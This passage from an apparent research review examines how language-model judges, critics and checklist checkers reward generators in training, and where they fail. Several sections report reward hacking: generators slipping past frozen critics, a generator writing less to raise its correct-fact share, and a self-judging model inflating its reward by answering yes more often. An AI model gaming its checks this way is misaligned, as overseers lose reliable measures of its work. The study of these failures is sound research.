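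The gains from retraining are better evidence that judges go out of date. Judges trained on stronger generators' responses beat those trained on weaker generators' responses by 4.1 points on average when judging stronger generators, and lost only 1.1 points when judging weaker ones. On MMLU-Pro, retraining gained 1.3 to 4.4 points.

Continuing to train an existing judge takes less compute than training a new one from scratch, but it worked less well than Singh and colleagues suggest. They conclude that it largely removes the new judge's advantage. In their raw accuracies, however, the new judge still led by about four points on stronger generators' responses for all three models, and Ministral gained nothing from the extra training. The continued judges had only one pass through the new data, against three for the new ones, so longer training might close the gap.

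Performance fell more with new questions than with new generators. The Mistral judge trained with DPO on stronger generators scored 79.1% on new responses to its training questions and 69.7% on new questions. It had probably learned some of the answers to its training questions, which would not help it check a memo.

None of these generators had trained against the judge, so this is a mild test. Retraining the checker also requires fresh verdicts from an answer key. Open-ended work has no such key, so a developer can retrain the checker only on checkable tasks, as Moonshot did with Kimi K2. This may correct weaknesses that appear in both kinds of work. But if the generator learns that the checker gives higher scores to memos with a long section on risks, new mathematics problems won't reveal that flaw.

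### Having a critic name one testable claim

*RLAC* bases rewards on an outside validator's result instead of the critic's verdict. The critic reads an output and names one requirement that the output probably fails, such as a fact in a biography or a test case for a program, and the validator tests it. If the output fails, the critic gets a reward of 1 and the generator gets 0. If it passes, the rewards are reversed.

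For a request s, an output a and a requirement c, let R(s, a, c) be 1 if the output meets the requirement and 0 if not. An output is fully correct only if the smallest of these values is 1, so it is enough to test the requirement most likely to fail. The generator and critic therefore pull the same quantity in opposite directions:

max over generators, min over critics, of E[R(s, a, c)].

With Qwen3-8B, the share of correct facts in eight-sentence biographies rose from 65.3% to 88.9% after training that used 77,000 validator calls. Training that checked every fact used 439,000 calls and reached 86.7%.

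A generator can quickly get past a critic that has been frozen. In the coding experiment, the share of a frozen critic's test cases that exposed real errors fell from 42.3% to 33.9% in three rounds, while a critic that kept training stayed above 39%. With biographies by the smaller Qwen3-4B, the frozen critic led to a slightly higher share of correct facts (82.5%, against 81.7% with the adapting critic), but only because the generator wrote less. Its biographies contained 17.8 correct facts on average, compared with 21.6 with the adapting critic and 19.6 before training.

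The validator is necessary, because accuracy fell below that of the untrained generator when the researchers replaced the validator's answers with random ones. Such a validator could check only the factual claims in a memo.

### Splitting a request into checkable items

Dash, Clavier and colleagues (2026), in *Soft-SVeRL*, break the request down instead. In their method, Soft-RLVR, one language model turns a request into K yes-or-no questions and another answers each of them about the response. With ρₖ equal to 1 for yes and 0 for no, the reward is

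R = (1/K) Σ ρₖ.

If a user asks for three bullet points that mention Paris and avoid the word "travel", a response that breaks one of the three rules earns 2/3.

As with Bhattarai and colleagues' rubrics, averaging reduces noise if the errors on different items are independent. The variance of the reward is then at most 1/(4K). The cost is that incomplete responses earn credit. With the 20-billion-parameter checker that Dash and colleagues measured, we can work out the average rewards for a request with six items:

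| Response | Checklist reward | Single verdict on the whole response |
|---|---|---|
| Meets all six requirements | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Meets five | 0.77 | 0.34 |

The single verdict separates the two responses by more than the checklist does (0.14 compared with 0.10), but its standard deviation is nearly 0.5, while the checklist's is about 0.14. The checklist therefore still gives the clearer signal if the errors are independent.

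Training with a 120-billion-parameter checker that used a checklist raised a 7-billion-parameter generator's score on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, from 73.9% to 85.0%. An exact rule-based checker gave 88.9%. With a checker this large, the checklist no longer helped, as single verdicts gave 85.6%. In shorter runs with the smaller checker, scores rose with the quality of the checklist. Lists written by the original generator gave 75.1%, lists by a stronger model gave 82.4%, and the true requirements gave 85.9%.

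The worst failure came when one model was both generator and checker and was trained in both roles on its own verdicts. It could raise its reward just by answering yes more often, and its IFEval score fell to 55.1% in 400 steps. Dash and colleagues prevented this by penalising doubtful yes answers and training further on items with known labels, and the score reached 77.0%. The remedy again depends on some trustworthy labels, and also on requirements that can be split into separate items, which is hard to do with a requirement such as that a memo solve the right problem.

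### Declining to answer

A system can also abstain when the checker is unsure. This helps if mistakes get middling scores, but in the best-of-K example the worst mistakes get the highest scores, so raising the cut-off far enough would leave only wrong answers.

Selection also undermines statistical guarantees about when to abstain. A *conformal margin* is a fixed allowance around a score, set so that the true outcome falls inside it a stated fraction of the time. Wan and colleagues warn that this fraction no longer holds once a system uses the same scores to filter work. A margin that failed only for the ten bad mistakes would hold for 99% of all attempts but only 53% of the picks from 64.

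Asking several judges and abstaining when they disagree only partly solves the problem, because judges often make the same mistakes. Iyengar found that a third of the wrong answers to one set of maths problems were each accepted by at least six of eight judges. Suppose half of all answers are right. Each judge accepts right answers 90% of the time, accepts the same third of the wrong answers 80% of the time, and never accepts the other wrong answers. With one judge, 77% of accepted answers are right. With a majority vote of very many judges, this falls to 75%, because the majority will almost certainly accept any wrong answer that each judge has an 80% chance of accepting.

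### Bounding false acceptances

In *Verify to Amplify*, Balcan and colleagues give a guarantee for a system that combines a checker with a generator that writes one step at a time. The checker filters candidate steps, the generator tries again after a rejection, and the system outputs "I don't know" if it runs out of tries. Retrying at each step greatly improves the chance of a correct solution. Without retries, a generator that gets each of ten steps right 30% of the time would complete a correct solution only about six times in a million.

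Suppose the generator has a reasonable chance at every step on a share γ of problems. Let ε_s and ε_c be the error allowances for wrongly accepting and wrongly rejecting steps, and δ a small probability that training fails. If training succeeds, then

chance of a wrong solution ≤ ε_s, and

chance of "I don't know" ≤ (1 − γ) + ε_c + ε_s + δ.

With γ = 0.9, ε_c = 0.05 and the other two terms at 0.01, the system gives a wrong solution at most 1% of the time and abstains at most 17% of the time.

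A checker that must never accept a wrong step can be very slow to learn. If it has to find the right rule among 1,024 candidates, it can be forced to make 1,023 mistakes, all of them rejections of correct steps, whereas a checker that may err in both directions makes at most 10. Allowing even one false acceptance can remove most of those wrongful rejections.

The checker also has to learn from the situations its own verdicts create. In one construction by Balcan and colleagues, a wrongful rejection pushes the generator towards a faulty step it would otherwise almost never propose. A checker trained only on records of a perfect checker never sees that step, so it may later accept it. They prove that training on the checker's own interactions can reduce false acceptances by a factor that grows with the complexity of the checker's rules.

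These guarantees cover a generator that responds to the checker's feedback but does not change. If a developer trains the generator on the verdicts, the bound no longer applies. The proof also depends on the earlier assumption that some rule in the checker's class always agrees with the oracle. Such a rule plausibly exists for checking proofs or puzzle solutions. For design memos, there may be no consistent verdict for a rule to match, because experienced engineers disagree about them.
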